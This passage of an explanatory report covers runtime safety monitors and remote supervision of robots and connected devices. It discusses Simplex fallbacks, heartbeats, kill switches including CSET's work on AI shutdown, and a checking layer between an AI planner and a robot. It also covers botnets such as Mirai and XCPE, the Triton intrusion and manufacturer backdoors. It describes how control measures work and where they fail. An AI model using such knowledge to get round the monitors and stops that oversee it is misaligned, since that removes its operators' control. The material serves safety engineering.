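The formula assumes that the robot holds its speed until the brakes engage, which is not a safe assumption for unverified software. At 1.0 metre per second, the formula gives 0.53 metres. If faulty software accelerates the robot at 1 metre per second squared for the 0.2 seconds before the brakes engage, it reaches 1.2 metres per second and needs 0.70 metres to stop. The monitor has to use the larger figure. If the robot and a picker may be approaching each other at 1.5 metres per second each, the monitor must switch when they are 2.85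 metres apart.

A proof of safety applies to a real machine only if its assumptions hold for that machine. Phan and colleagues proved that their simulated rover never collides with anything, assuming that obstacles stay still and the rover can stop instantly. If the warehouse robot could stop instantly, a monitor checking ten times a second would need only 0.15 metres of warning.

The same reasoning works for hazards other than collisions. Phan and colleagues also wanted to keep the rover from running out of power, although it had no map of the obstacles or the charging stations. Its fallback is to retrace its path to the last station it passed. The monitor triggers this as soon as the battery might not cover the energy the rover could use before the next check, the energy to undo that movement, a 180-degree turn, and the journey back along the path so far. In one simulation, the rover turned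 back with 29.07 units of charge out of 100 and reached the station with 0.07 left. The simulation had no errors in movement or position, so a real rover would need a larger reserve.

The rover in this example also needs two fallbacks at once. One part of its software chooses where to go and another steers it there. If the first part switches to "return to the station" while the second keeps steering as usual, the rover may take a longer route than the battery allows. Phan and colleagues therefore make the switch in the first part trigger the switch in the second, since a separate monitor around each part would not have been enough.

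### Reporting a violation and preventing one

Some monitors report problems without controlling the machine. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) describes runtime verification, in which a monitor receives events from a running system and checks whether they satisfy a formal property, either live or later from a log. Monitoring without control suits problems that develop slowly, such as a robot that brakes hard at the same corner every afternoon, but it does not protect a picker two metres away, because the robot keeps moving while someone reads the report.

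Runtime enforcement lets the monitor change what the machine does. It can reject a command, hand control to a fallback, as Simplex does, or alter the command as little as possible. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that calculate the safe command closest to the one the main controller issued. With such a filter, a robot approaching a shelf would slow gradually instead of braking hard at the last moment. The calculation needs more computing power, however.

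How a monitor can stop a robot's task depends on whether the robot has already accepted it. ROSMonitoring is a tool for the Robot Operating System (ROS), which many developers use to connect the parts of a robot's software. Paltrinieri and Ferrando extended it to cover long-running tasks, such as driving to a shelf or moving an arm. The monitor can reject a task before it starts, but once the robot has accepted the task, the monitor has to request a cancellation. Blocking the robot's progress messages would only hide the movement from the software that requested it, and the robot would keep moving.

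### Writing a rule as a formula

To check a rule automatically, engineers need to write it in a language with an exact meaning. A common choice is linear temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. *G* means "at every moment from now on" and *F* means "now or at some later moment". Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, began with the rule that a robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within five centimetres. They wrote it as

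*G*(too_close → *F* stopped).

The formula means that whenever the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually stops. This is weaker than the original rule, which required it to stop immediately, because the checking tool could not handle deadlines. A robot that hits a wall and stops ten seconds later still satisfies the formula. The warehouse robot takes 1.1 seconds to react and brake, so a more useful rule for it would be *G*(too_close → *F*≤1.2 s stopped), which requires it to stop within 1.2 seconds.

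Someone also has to define "too close", and even an exact formula can use the wrong distance. With the warehouse robot's brakes and reaction time, a threshold of five centimetres would prevent collisions only at speeds below about 0.26 metres per second.

Formulas can also coordinate parts of a robot that do not share information. Paltrinieri and Ferrando used a robot whose navigation software and arm software had no information about each other's activity. One of their rules, *G*(arm_request → ¬navigation_active), where ¬ means "not", forbids the robot to start a new arm movement while it is driving.

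### What researchers have proved

A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, which no set of tests can do. *LEANSAFEHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor for robots that share a workspace with people. The monitor is written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. It uses the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force and any emergency signal to rate the situation as safe, warning, danger or emergency. It then commands the robot to continue, slow down, or make a protective or emergency stop.

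Proofs checked in Lean show that the monitor lets the robot continue unrestricted only if it has rated the situation safe, and that it always chooses the mildest response its policy permits. The proofs apply to the program that makes the decisions, not to a separate model of it, so no mismatch between model and program can introduce errors. But they hold for any thresholds, so a monitor set to stop the robot one millimetre from a person's face would satisfy every theorem. Rashid leaves validating the thresholds to whoever installs the monitor.

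The Safe-ROS proofs also cover only part of the path from obstacle to brake. Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible behaviour of a program, on the small program that determines when the robot should stop. They showed that if this program records that the robot is too close to something, it will eventually record that the robot has stopped. The proof does not cover the sensors and motors that determine whether those records are true. The researchers also proved that, after a stop request, the component that passes commands to the wheels sends only zero speeds. However, this proof applies to a model of the component written in the verification language Dafny, while the robot runs a version written in Python.

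Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, place a checking layer between an AI agent that plans tasks and the robot that performs them. The layer can allow an action, modify it, deny it or refer it to a person. They prove that no action reaches the robot without passing the checks, but the proof assumes that the robot accepts commands only from the checking layer. Establishing this would take most of the effort on a real robot with a maintenance port, a manufacturer's update channel and a hand-held controller.

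### What researchers have tested

Of these four recent systems, only Safe-ROS has run on a physical robot. Benjumea and colleagues used a small four-wheeled robot designed to visit three inspection points and return. They first tested it in a simulated nuclear waste store, where the monitor intervened so often that they had to adjust the route planner to keep the robot away from walls. The monitor still had to stop it several times. They then tested the robot in a laboratory at the University of Manchester, where they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while it was driving. It stopped every time an obstacle came within the threshold. These tests support the basic design, but the laboratory was a much easier setting than a nuclear site with radiation, cramped passages and years of wear.

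Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested their rules on a simulated mobile robot with an arm. In one scenario, the robot picked up a box and began a five-metre drive. After two metres, another program sent a request to open the gripper. Without the monitor, the robot dropped the box, but with it, the robot rejected the request and kept driving with the box. The researchers did not have to modify the standard navigation and arm software, which matters to companies that buy such software.

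However, in a separate benchmark with very short computing tasks, the monitor made the typical run take 6.5 times as long. The typical delay was about 5 to 17 milliseconds per task, depending on how much data the task produced. A warehouse robot moves 2.5 centimetres in 17 milliseconds, so the delay would hardly matter when the monitor approves a ten-second drive. It could matter if the monitor had to approve each of the many speed commands within the drive. The benchmark ran its tasks one at a time, so it did not measure the extra delay when several tasks wait for the same monitor.

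Rashid ran the Lean monitor on seven invented situations. In one, the person was at a safe distance but the contact force was too high, and the monitor correctly issued a protective stop command. The monitor has not yet received data from a live sensor or controlled a physical robot.

In simulations, Qin and colleagues' checking layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began. Two simpler designs that check only the plan did equally well, but they detected no violations once the robot was moving. The checking layer detected 61.3% of these later violations and reduced the share in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%.

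That 61.3% largely reflects the researchers' decision to give the simulated monitor an average 60% chance of noticing each violation, so it is little evidence of how well a real monitor would do. When they raised the chance to 100%, detection rose to 96.4%, but they did not measure how many false alarms this would cause. The detection rate for people who came too close was only 24.8%, mainly because the monitor looked for them only in settings labelled as shared with humans. It would not look for a cleaner who walked into an aisle labelled as robot-only.

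### Why the stop needs its own path

A monitor needs its own processor and its own connection to the brakes, just as functional-safety engineers want a separate stopping circuit. If the monitor shares the main computer and the navigation software freezes that computer, the monitor freezes too, and the motors may keep following the last command.

Sha sets three conditions for the simple part of a Simplex system. It must be protected from corruption by faults in the complex software, it must always run on time, and it must work correctly despite the faults its designers planned for. Sha and colleagues have worked on building the simple controller into a chip, where faults in the operating system cannot affect it. On the warehouse robots, the same separation should extend to updates. If the manufacturer's regular navigation update could also overwrite the monitor, one faulty or malicious update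 could disable both the navigation software and the monitor.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor in Safe-ROS is not yet separate from the navigation software. The two share a computer and a laser scanner, and the stop signal travels through ROS. The researchers eventually want to use separate processors and additional sensors. ROSMonitoring has a similar weakness once a task has started, because it must send a cancel request to the software performing the task, which may not respond if it has hung. Such a monitor can coordinate programs that are working properly, but a robot that could injure someone also needs a way to stop that bypasses those programs.

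The monitor can also fail, so designers have to choose whether the machine then halts or continues without protection. Qin and colleagues chose to halt by default, but note that halting can itself cause failures in time-critical operations.

### Missing rules, shared sensors and needless stops

The most serious objection is that a monitor enforces only the rules someone thought to write. Leveson argues that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements. If so, even a perfectly verified monitor may not prevent most of them. No distance or speed rule would have stopped the New Jersey robot from puncturing the can of bear repellent. Benjumea and colleagues recommend their design mainly for bounded settings with well-defined hazards.

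Supporters can reply that a page of rules is far easier to review than a learned controller, and that engineers can add a rule after an accident without retraining anything. Hobbs and colleagues add that verifying the monitor gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification each time the main controller changes. This is a large advantage for a fleet that gets new software every few weeks, although the monitor may still need verifying again after an update that raises the robots' top speed, because that changes the distance they need to stop. The reply is convincing for collisions and excessive speed, which a short rule can describe, but much less so for dangers that depend on what the robot is carrying or what a person is about to do.

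A monitor also needs accurate information. If robot 37's scanner is five degrees out of line and supplies both the navigation software and the monitor, both will get the picker's position wrong. A second sensor of a different type would help, as would checks for missing or implausible readings. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed, because incorrect orientation data could make it fly the jet into the ground. The pilot then carries on without it. A warehouse robot has no pilot, so losing the monitor's sensor should trigger the fallback.

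The fallback may itself be dangerous. An F-16 cannot stop in mid-air, and Benjumea and colleagues point out that an inspection robot may stop next to a hazard. Designers can instead have an aircraft circle or a rover retrace its path. They can also have the monitor simulate the fallback before each step and keep the last plan that worked. According to Hobbs and colleagues, some researchers do this to avoid verifying the fallback in advance. But the simulation becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs, and it covers only the hazards in its model. Fallbacks can also conflict. If a picker steps in front of a robot while a forklift is close behind it, one rule may require braking and another moving on. Hobbs and colleagues describe how best to combine fallbacks as an open research question.

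Finally, users may switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. To find out when an intervention would feel unnecessary, they had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded from these flights that the system should act only when the pilot had less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid a crash.

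The monitor can also intervene too often because the robot hovers at the limit. The monitor brakes, the robot becomes recoverable again, the main controller speeds up, and the monitor brakes again. Designers can prevent this by keeping the fallback in control until a further condition is met, such as the robot having stopped and the aisle being clear.

Waiting until the last moment to stop the machine avoids needless stops only if the monitor is set for the machine's actual braking rate. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, the warehouse robot's switching distance rises from 1.05 to 1.80 metres. A monitor set for a dry floor would therefore let the robot hit an obstacle when the floor is wet. Setting it for a wet floor prevents this, but stops the robot 75 centimetres too early on most days, when the floor is dry. The designer can accept the extra stops, lower the robot's speed, or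 add a way to measure the floor's grip, though that measurement could also fail.

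## The case for remote supervision and remote stopping

The first robot to cross a wet patch takes longer to stop than its monitor is set to allow for. If the robot reports this, the server can lower the speed limit in that aisle before the other 99 robots arrive. A monitor set for full speed on a dry floor triggers a stop at a distance of 1.05 metres. At 1.1 metres per second, a robot can still stop within that distance with half its usual braking rate.

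Fleet operators, security teams that respond to incidents and some policy analysts argue that people should be able to observe, limit, update and stop machines remotely. Some failures are visible only across many machines, and some machines have nobody beside them. Remote supervision is mainly useful against dangers that develop over minutes, days or weeks, so the argument doesn't depend on a remote supervisor reacting quickly enough to save a picker two metres from a robot.

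### What a whole fleet can reveal

Suppose a software update doubles how often the warehouse robots brake hard, from once per 100 hours of driving to once per 50. A robot that drives ten hours a shift would go from braking hard once every ten shifts to once every five, and nobody watching that robot alone would notice for weeks. The whole fleet drives 1,000 hours a shift, so its total would rise from about 10 hard-braking events a shift to about 20. Without the update, the fleet would have 20 or more in only about one shift in 300.

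Remote reports can also help with a single machine if the danger grows slowly enough. In the Ocado fire at Andover, 34 minutes passed between ignition and an engineer first seeing the fire. Sending temperature readings from the charging units to a staffed control room might have shortened that delay a great deal, if someone there had been responsible for acting on them.

A remote supervisor can handle only so many alerts. If each of 100 robots sends an alert every two hours on average, and each alert takes about a minute to deal with, one supervisor is busy for 50 minutes of every hour. Alerts arrive irregularly, so they queue, and a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of five minutes. If a shared fault makes all 100 robots send an alert at once, the last one waits more than an hour and a half. Software can reduce that delay by grouping identical alerts, but a robot still needs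 to protect the people around it until the supervisor responds.

### From a health report to a fleet stop

The tools available to a remote supervisor differ in how much work they interrupt. In the warehouse they might look like this, from the mildest to the most severe:

| Tool | Example | What it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Health report | Robot 37 sends the results of its scanner's self-test | Nothing |
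| Speed or area limit | Robots slow down in the wet aisle or avoid it | Some deliveries arrive late |
| Withdrawal of permission to act | Robots may no longer lift a type of crate that has been breaking | One kind of task |
| Network isolation | The router blocks a camera that has begun contacting unknown addresses | The camera's picture and alerts |
| Software rollback | The robots return to last week's navigation software | Work during the restart, and any improvements in the new version |
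| Remote stop of one robot | The supervisor stops robot 37 after three hard stops in an hour | One robot and the aisle it blocks |
| Fleet stop | The supervisor stops all 100 robots because an intruder controls the server | The whole warehouse |

Whether to stop a machine before isolating it from the network depends on the machine. When a thermostat that keeps its own heating schedule is isolated, the owner loses little more than the use of a phone app. Isolating a moving robot cuts off the supervisor's stop command, so the supervisor should stop the robot first, unless it stops by itself when the link fails.

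*Beyond the Collision*, a Machine Design article on humanoid robots, also favours mild measures, with robots assessing the situation and slowing down, rerouting or pausing instead of defaulting to a full emergency stop.

Remote supervision and stopping are compatible with local protection if network commands can only add restrictions. A command could lower a robot's speed limit, for example, but never raise it above the limit set in the safety circuit. An intruder could still halt a warehouse, which is one reason some security researchers distrust remote stops altogether.

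If the network loses 1% of messages independently, a stop command sent once to a fleet of 100 robots reaches all of them only 37% of the time. Sending it three times raises this to 99.99%, and the server should keep repeating the command until every robot confirms. Restarting takes longer if someone has to check each robot and the area around it. At two minutes per robot, checking all 100 takes three hours and 20 minutes.

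### How many missing messages to tolerate

A robot that has lost its connection cannot receive any of these commands. To handle this, the server usually sends each robot heartbeats, here ten times a second, and the robot stops if it misses too many in a row. The supervisor can also stop robots when commands aren't getting through by having the server stop sending heartbeats.

The designer has to choose how many missing messages to tolerate. If the 100 robots run around the clock, the server sends 86.4 million heartbeats a day. With an independent 1% chance of losing each one, the chance of losing any particular three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the robots stop after three misses, the fleet therefore has about 86 false stops a day. At two minutes each, they would take up nearly three hours of the supervisor's day. If the robots stop after five misses instead, the chance falls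 to 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, and the fleet has about one false stop every 116 days. Waiting for the two extra messages takes 0.2 seconds, during which a robot travels another 0.3 metres.

The estimated benefit of tolerating five misses depends on the losses being independent, and radio losses often aren't. A robot that drives behind a steel rack may lose every message until it comes out again. Suppose the average loss is still 1%, but after one lost message the next has a 50% chance of being lost too. Bursts of losses then begin at 0.5% of messages, and a quarter of these bursts last at least three messages. Stopping after three misses would then cause about 108,000 false stops a day, over 1,000 times the first estimate. Waiting for five misses would reduce them by a factor of four, rather than the factor of 10,000 expected if losses were independent.

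| Misses before stopping | False stops if losses are independent | False stops if losses come in bursts | Distance from loss of link to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86 a day | 108,000 a day | 1.35 metres |
| 5 | One in 116 days | 27,000 a day | 1.65 metres |
| 10 | Practically none | 840 a day | 2.40 metres |
| 20 | Practically none | 0.8 a day | 3.90 metres |

The distances include 0.1 seconds of reaction time and 0.75 metres of braking. Even the third column is optimistic, because its figures are based on the robots being independent of one another. If a Wi-Fi access point restarts and takes 30 seconds, every robot it serves will stop, whichever row the designer chose. Engineers therefore need to measure how long the gaps last at each site and how many robots they affect, since the average loss rate is a poor guide to either.

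How long a robot may drive without a link depends on what the link is for. If the robot's own scanner and brake protect the pickers, the heartbeat mainly limits how long the robot can follow outdated instructions, such as a route through an aisle that has since closed. A limit of two seconds, or 20 missed heartbeats, may then be acceptable. If a remote supervisor is the pickers' only protection, even three missed heartbeats may be too many.

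A robot can also respond in steps. If it slows to 0.5 metres per second after three misses and stops after 20, it travels about 1.9 metres after losing the link, compared with 3.9 metres at full speed. On the network with bursts, however, each robot would slow down about 45 times an hour, and improving the warehouse's Wi-Fi would help more than refining the rule.

### When a robot loses permission in the middle of a task

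A missing heartbeat can also mean that the robot's permission to act has run out. In this design, each heartbeat renews the permission for a short time, and a robot that stops receiving them has to end its task. How it should end the task depends on how far it has got. If it hasn't touched the crate yet, it can just stop. If the crate is halfway onto a shelf, stopping may leave it hanging over the edge, so pushing it the rest of the way may be better.

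Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams should define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that a robot responds correctly whenever its authorization is withdrawn. Engineers may have defined some of these already. PackML, a common set of states for packaging machines, distinguishes holding, stopping and aborting. ISA-88, a standard for batch processes such as mixing chemicals, has similar states, and many valves move to a set position when they lose power. Gill-Lakhowal recommends checking that these existing exit states cover the robot's tasks.

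Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard. A robot may be working perfectly in an empty aisle when the supervisor learns that the crate it is moving belongs to another company. The movement is safe but no longer authorized. The robot will brake hard for no reason if its software treats every withdrawal as a fault, and it will finish moving the crate if the software reacts only to hazards.

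Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing the exits by withdrawing authorization at random points and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. If a 60-second task contains a two-second stretch in which stopping would drop the crate, a random test has a one-in-30 chance of falling within it, so the team needs 89 tests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. It makes sense to add tests at moments that engineers already suspect are risky, such as when the robot's grip changes. Gill-Lakhowal also wants records of how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motor or valve, who approved the exit and what authority the robot had throughout the action.

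### Updates and the way back

Speed limits and stops reduce the harm a fault can do, while an update can remove the fault. But an update can also put a new fault into every machine on the same night, as happened with Nest thermostats. Operators reduce this risk by updating a few machines first.

Suppose a new version of the navigation software has a defect that causes a near miss once per 100 hours of driving. If all 100 robots receive it at once, the warehouse can expect ten near misses in the first shift. If only five robots receive it, they drive 50 hours a shift, and over six shifts they can expect three near misses, with a 95% chance of at least one. However, the other 95 robots wait six shifts for the update, which is a problem if it closes a security hole that attackers are already using.

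Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a more elaborate procedure on a simulated robot that handles objects. Each new version of a skill first had to pass checks that the rest of the software could still call it, that existing rules still constrained it, that its behaviour had not worsened and that the robot could still recover from its errors. It then ran in an isolated test environment. Next, in a stage called shadow deployment, it ran alongside the old version without controlling the robot. It could take over only after this stage, with monitoring and the option to roll back.

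Over six rounds of upgrades, immediately replacing skills gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. The staged procedure had no unsafe activations and a success rate of 67.4%. When behaviour drifted after a new version took over, rollback worked in 79.8% of cases. A simulation with 15 random seeds cannot predict how often rollback would work in a real fleet. But if rollback fails in even a small share of cases, a supervisor needs some other way to stop the machine.

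Rollback also works only if the machine can still receive it. A thermostat with an empty battery cannot download a correction. Designers can keep the previous software version in the device's memory and have a watchdog restore it if the new one fails to start. This would not have been enough for a defect like Nest's, which drained the battery while the software kept running. The device would also have needed to check its battery and restore the old version while it still had power.

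### Mirai and the devices nobody watched

Many connected devices have had neither a supervisor nor reliable updates. In 2016 the Mirai malware exploited this to build a botnet, a network of infected devices that an attacker controls. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) covers seven months of its activity and reports a peak of 600,000 infections.

Bursztein, in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, explains how Mirai spread. An infected device scanned random Internet addresses for other devices and tried to log in with 64 common default combinations of user name and password. When one worked, it reported the new device to a control server, which then infected that device. Mirai began from a single host on 1 August 2016 and at first doubled in size every 76 minutes. By the end of its first day, it had infected over 65,000 devices. Most of those the researchers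 could identify were routers and cameras.

Mirai's operators used these devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which send a target so much traffic that it cannot serve its real users. On 21 October, one such attack on Dyn, a company that translates website names into network addresses, made Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and many other sites unreachable for many people. The French hosting company OVH counted 145,000 devices in an attack that peaked at about one terabit per second, or roughly seven megabits per second from each device, about as much as a video stream. An owner might have noticed a slow connection, but an attacking camera could have kept showing a normal picture.

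Bursztein recommends that manufacturers eliminate default passwords, limit the rate of login attempts and make automatic updates mandatory, because people rarely update connected devices by hand. But attackers can also exploit remote maintenance. In November 2016, a variant of Mirai attacked routers through a protocol that Internet providers use to manage them remotely. It was meant to take control of Deutsche Telekom customers' routers, but an error in the malware knocked 900,000 of them offline.

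### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

More recent botnets do not always have to guess a password. Claremont Graduate University (2025) describes three ways BADBOX 2.0 reached Android devices. Some devices came with the malware installed, others downloaded it from a control server when the owner first switched them on, and others received it in an app from an unofficial store.

In March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the botnets Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four botnets had infected a combined total of over three million devices, including video recorders, webcams and routers. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, about 30 times the size of Mirai's attack on OVH. U.S. investigators seized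 Internet domains and virtual servers the operators used to send commands, and Canadian and German authorities targeted the operators.

The KimWolf botnet infected millions of Android TV boxes almost overnight, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). It entered home networks through residential proxy services, which let paying customers send traffic through other people's Internet connections. A firewall that blocks outside connections offers little protection against an attacker who comes in through a box already in the home. After Synthient, a company that tracks these services, publicized the weakness in January 2026, dozens of proxy providers fixed their networks, and KimWolf split into much smaller pieces that network operators could handle more easily.

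Investigators have also acted against the proxy services themselves. iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* reports that Google dismantled much of one service's infrastructure, which put millions of devices out of attackers' reach. In July 2026 the FBI and its partners seized hundreds of domains linked to another service, NetNut, and to a botnet of TV boxes called Popa. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) notes that these networks had infected devices with variants of Mirai, ten years after the original appeared.

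In the autumn of 2026, Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* concluded with high confidence that Videostrong, a Chinese maker of TV boxes, had deliberately built a backdoor into its products. The resulting botnet included over 1.3 million boxes. Videostrong sold access to criminals, who used the boxes for advertising fraud and as proxies. Google and its partners took down the control domains of both Videostrong and its customers, and expect this to cut the criminals off from at least ten million other infected devices. Krebs on Security reports that the same malware was also in some telehealth devices and karaoke machines.

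These operations are good evidence for remote intervention, because most owners did not know that their boxes were infected and no one could have visited millions of homes. But seizing a control server does not repair the devices it controlled, and other attackers may use the same weakness. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reports that by September DDoS attacks were fewer but more intense, partly because attackers were also hijacking cloud servers. The XCPE case also complicates the advice to make updates automatic, since an automatic update protects the owner only if the company that sends it is honest.

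### Blocking traffic a device has no reason to send

The owner of a network can limit what an infected device does without waiting for its manufacturer or the police. A light bulb needs to contact the service that controls it, but not a printer or a news site. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019), also known as RFC 8520, is an Internet standard based on this observation.

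When a device joins the network, it sends the router or switch a web address. A program called the MUD manager (for "manufacturer usage description") uses this address to fetch a file from the manufacturer's server and checks the file's digital signature. The file lists the connections the device needs. The manager translates the list into rules for this network, and the router or switch enforces them. For a printer, the rules might let anyone print but allow only local computers to change its settings.

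The file for the warehouse's security camera might allow connections to the local video recorder, a time server and the manufacturer's update server, and deny everything else. If Mirai infected the camera, the router would block its scans of random addresses. A healthy camera would not send this traffic, so the blocked scans would also help diagnose the problem, making the router in effect a runtime monitor for the camera.

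According to Lear and colleagues, the file contains suggestions, and the network's administrator decides whether to follow them. It does not replace fixing vulnerabilities, and it is unsuitable for general-purpose computers or devices that need to contact many different places. Lear and colleagues designed it mainly to protect devices from attack, and say it may protect others from the device only in some circumstances.

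The standard would have worked much better against Mirai than against XCPE. A camera needs very few connections, so almost all the traffic from an infected one stands out. A TV box may legitimately contact many streaming services. The file listing its permitted connections also comes from the manufacturer, and a company willing to install a backdoor could add its own control server to that file. The administrator would need an independent source of rules, or at least a way to notice that a TV box was sending far more data than it received.

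### Matching the action to the incident

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out how to choose between interventions of this kind. It discusses AI systems in general, in response to proposals in the United States to require emergency shutdown mechanisms for them. It describes possible interventions at several levels, from chips and data centres through networks to software. At each level, one or more "intervention owners" have the technical ability to act, and they may be neither the developer nor the owner of the system.

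An intervention at any level can be narrow or broad. Someone who controls a network can block one address or many, and someone who controls a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader actions cause more disruption, so Feldgoise and colleagues advise asking where the incident comes from and which action, or combination of actions, will halt it with the least disruption. They also advise finding out in advance who can carry it out, how to reach them and how to verify that it worked.

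The delivery robots that blocked a Chicago pavement are an easy case. A deployment error caused the incident, and the company controlled both the software and the robots, so it could have held back the robots still at the station while it corrected the error. The XCPE botnet was harder. The boxes' manufacturer was responsible for it, and their owners didn't know about it. The companies and authorities that could usefully intervene were those able to take down the control domains.

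Choosing the narrowest effective action is sound advice, but early in an incident nobody may know which narrow actions will work. The machines keep moving while the supervisor finds out, and in ten minutes the 100 warehouse robots travel a total of 90 kilometres. If one robot is behaving strangely, stopping that robot is a sensible first step. If the cause may be an intruder with access to the server, it is safer to stop the whole fleet, find out how far the intruder got, and then release the unaffected robots in groups.

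Verifying a stop can also be harder than ordering one. If three of the 100 robots don't confirm a fleet stop, they probably stopped when the heartbeat ended, but someone will have to go and check.

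## The case against remote control by makers and states

If an intruder takes over a warehouse's server, a supervisor can stop all 100 robots, but the intruder could have sent the same command. Security researchers, advocates of owners' rights and national-security agencies all object to remote control for this reason. The researchers worry mostly about intruders, the owners' advocates about manufacturers that keep control of a product after selling it, and the agencies about foreign governments that could give those manufacturers orders.

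The danger grows with the number of machines that one channel reaches. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 100 robots to each of 500 warehouses. A thief who steals one warehouse's key for sending stop commands can stop 100 robots, while a thief who steals the manufacturer's key can stop 50,000. If every key has a 1% chance of being stolen each year, thieves could stop the robots at about five warehouses a year when each warehouse has its own key, or at all 500 at once about once a century when they share one. The manufacturer may guard its key better than most warehouses would, but thieves also have far more reason to steal it.

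### The Triton intrusion

In the most serious known attack on a safety system, intruders in 2017 reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, using malware that investigators named Triton. The controllers, made by Schneider Electric, shut the plant down if, for example, pressure rises too high, and are separate from the ones that run it. That December, the security company FireEye reported that some of the safety controllers had detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and entered a fail-safe state, which halted the process. The plant's owner investigated the shutdown and found the malware.

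The break-in and the shutdown were real misuse, but the intruders' aim is inferred. FireEye judged with moderate confidence that they halted the plant by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage. In 2022 US prosecutors unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute.

The Triton attack is a difficult case for functional-safety engineers, who want protection in a separate circuit that the network can't override. The plant that was attacked had separate safety controllers, but they could be reprogrammed over a network. Each had a physical key switch to block such changes, but someone had left it in the position that allowed them. A warehouse robot's stopping circuit would have the same weakness if its manufacturer could update it over Wi-Fi. However, a comparison between redundant processors, which is a standard diagnostic for hardware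 faults, exposed the intrusion.

### Remote access to robots in homes and laboratories

In March 2025, AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* described an undocumented remote-access service on the Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. The disclosure was based on work by the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre. The service started whenever the robot did, and it gave Unitree, or anyone else with a valid key, complete control of the robot and a way into the owner's network. Unitree cancelled the known key two days after the report, but it could issue another, so AHA! advised worried owners to disable the service.

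The chair of the US House committee on China called the service an intentional breach of national security, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Unitree replied that its newer models were more secure and did not have this vulnerability. The researchers proved that outsiders could take control, but the disclosure lists no case of anyone doing so to harm an owner. The purpose of the hidden service is also unclear, since a company might have installed the same one to make robots easier to repair.

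IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a different flaw in some of the company's newer models, a wireless weakness affecting two four-legged robots and two humanoids. It gave an attacker complete access, and a compromised robot could take over others nearby without human help. The researchers warned of an outbreak, which would resemble the spread of Mirai, but had not seen one. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had fixed most of the problems, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025).

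Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI* that the G1 humanoid robot sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the operator. They did not establish what anyone did with the data. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) adds that the robot has a service that receives updates and commands, so the connection could be used for control as well as monitoring. Yet Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that others may be less secure.

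The software engineer Sammy Azdoufal gained the widest access by accident. Early in 2026 he wanted to steer his new DJI robot vacuum with a game controller, and DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, which let him open their live camera feeds (Lichtenberg, 2026). DJI said it had always encrypted the connections. DroneXL (2026) accepts this but considers it irrelevant, because encryption protects data on its way to the server and does not limit what a logged-in user can see there. TechSpot reports that DJI also said very few people had exploited the flaw and nearly all of them were security researchers. If so, there was little misuse, but only DJI can check that claim.

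### Ruter's test of two buses

Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo region, checked two electric buses for such access before anything had gone wrong. It drove them into a mountain to isolate them from outside signals and examined their connections. *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong had a mobile connection through which the maker could reach the control system for its battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras were not connected to the internet.

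About 850 Yutong buses operate in Norway, according to EVMagz. Ruter found no evidence that anyone had misused Yutong's remote access, ScandAsia reports, and Yutong had a legitimate maintenance use for it. The buses also have drivers, who could at least help passengers if a bus stopped. Still, RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research institute, treats the case as a warning for Singapore's national security.

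The other bus, a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL, could not receive updates remotely, so Ruter had little to examine. This protects such buses, but technicians have to update them by hand. If each update took half an hour, updating 850 buses would take 425 hours.

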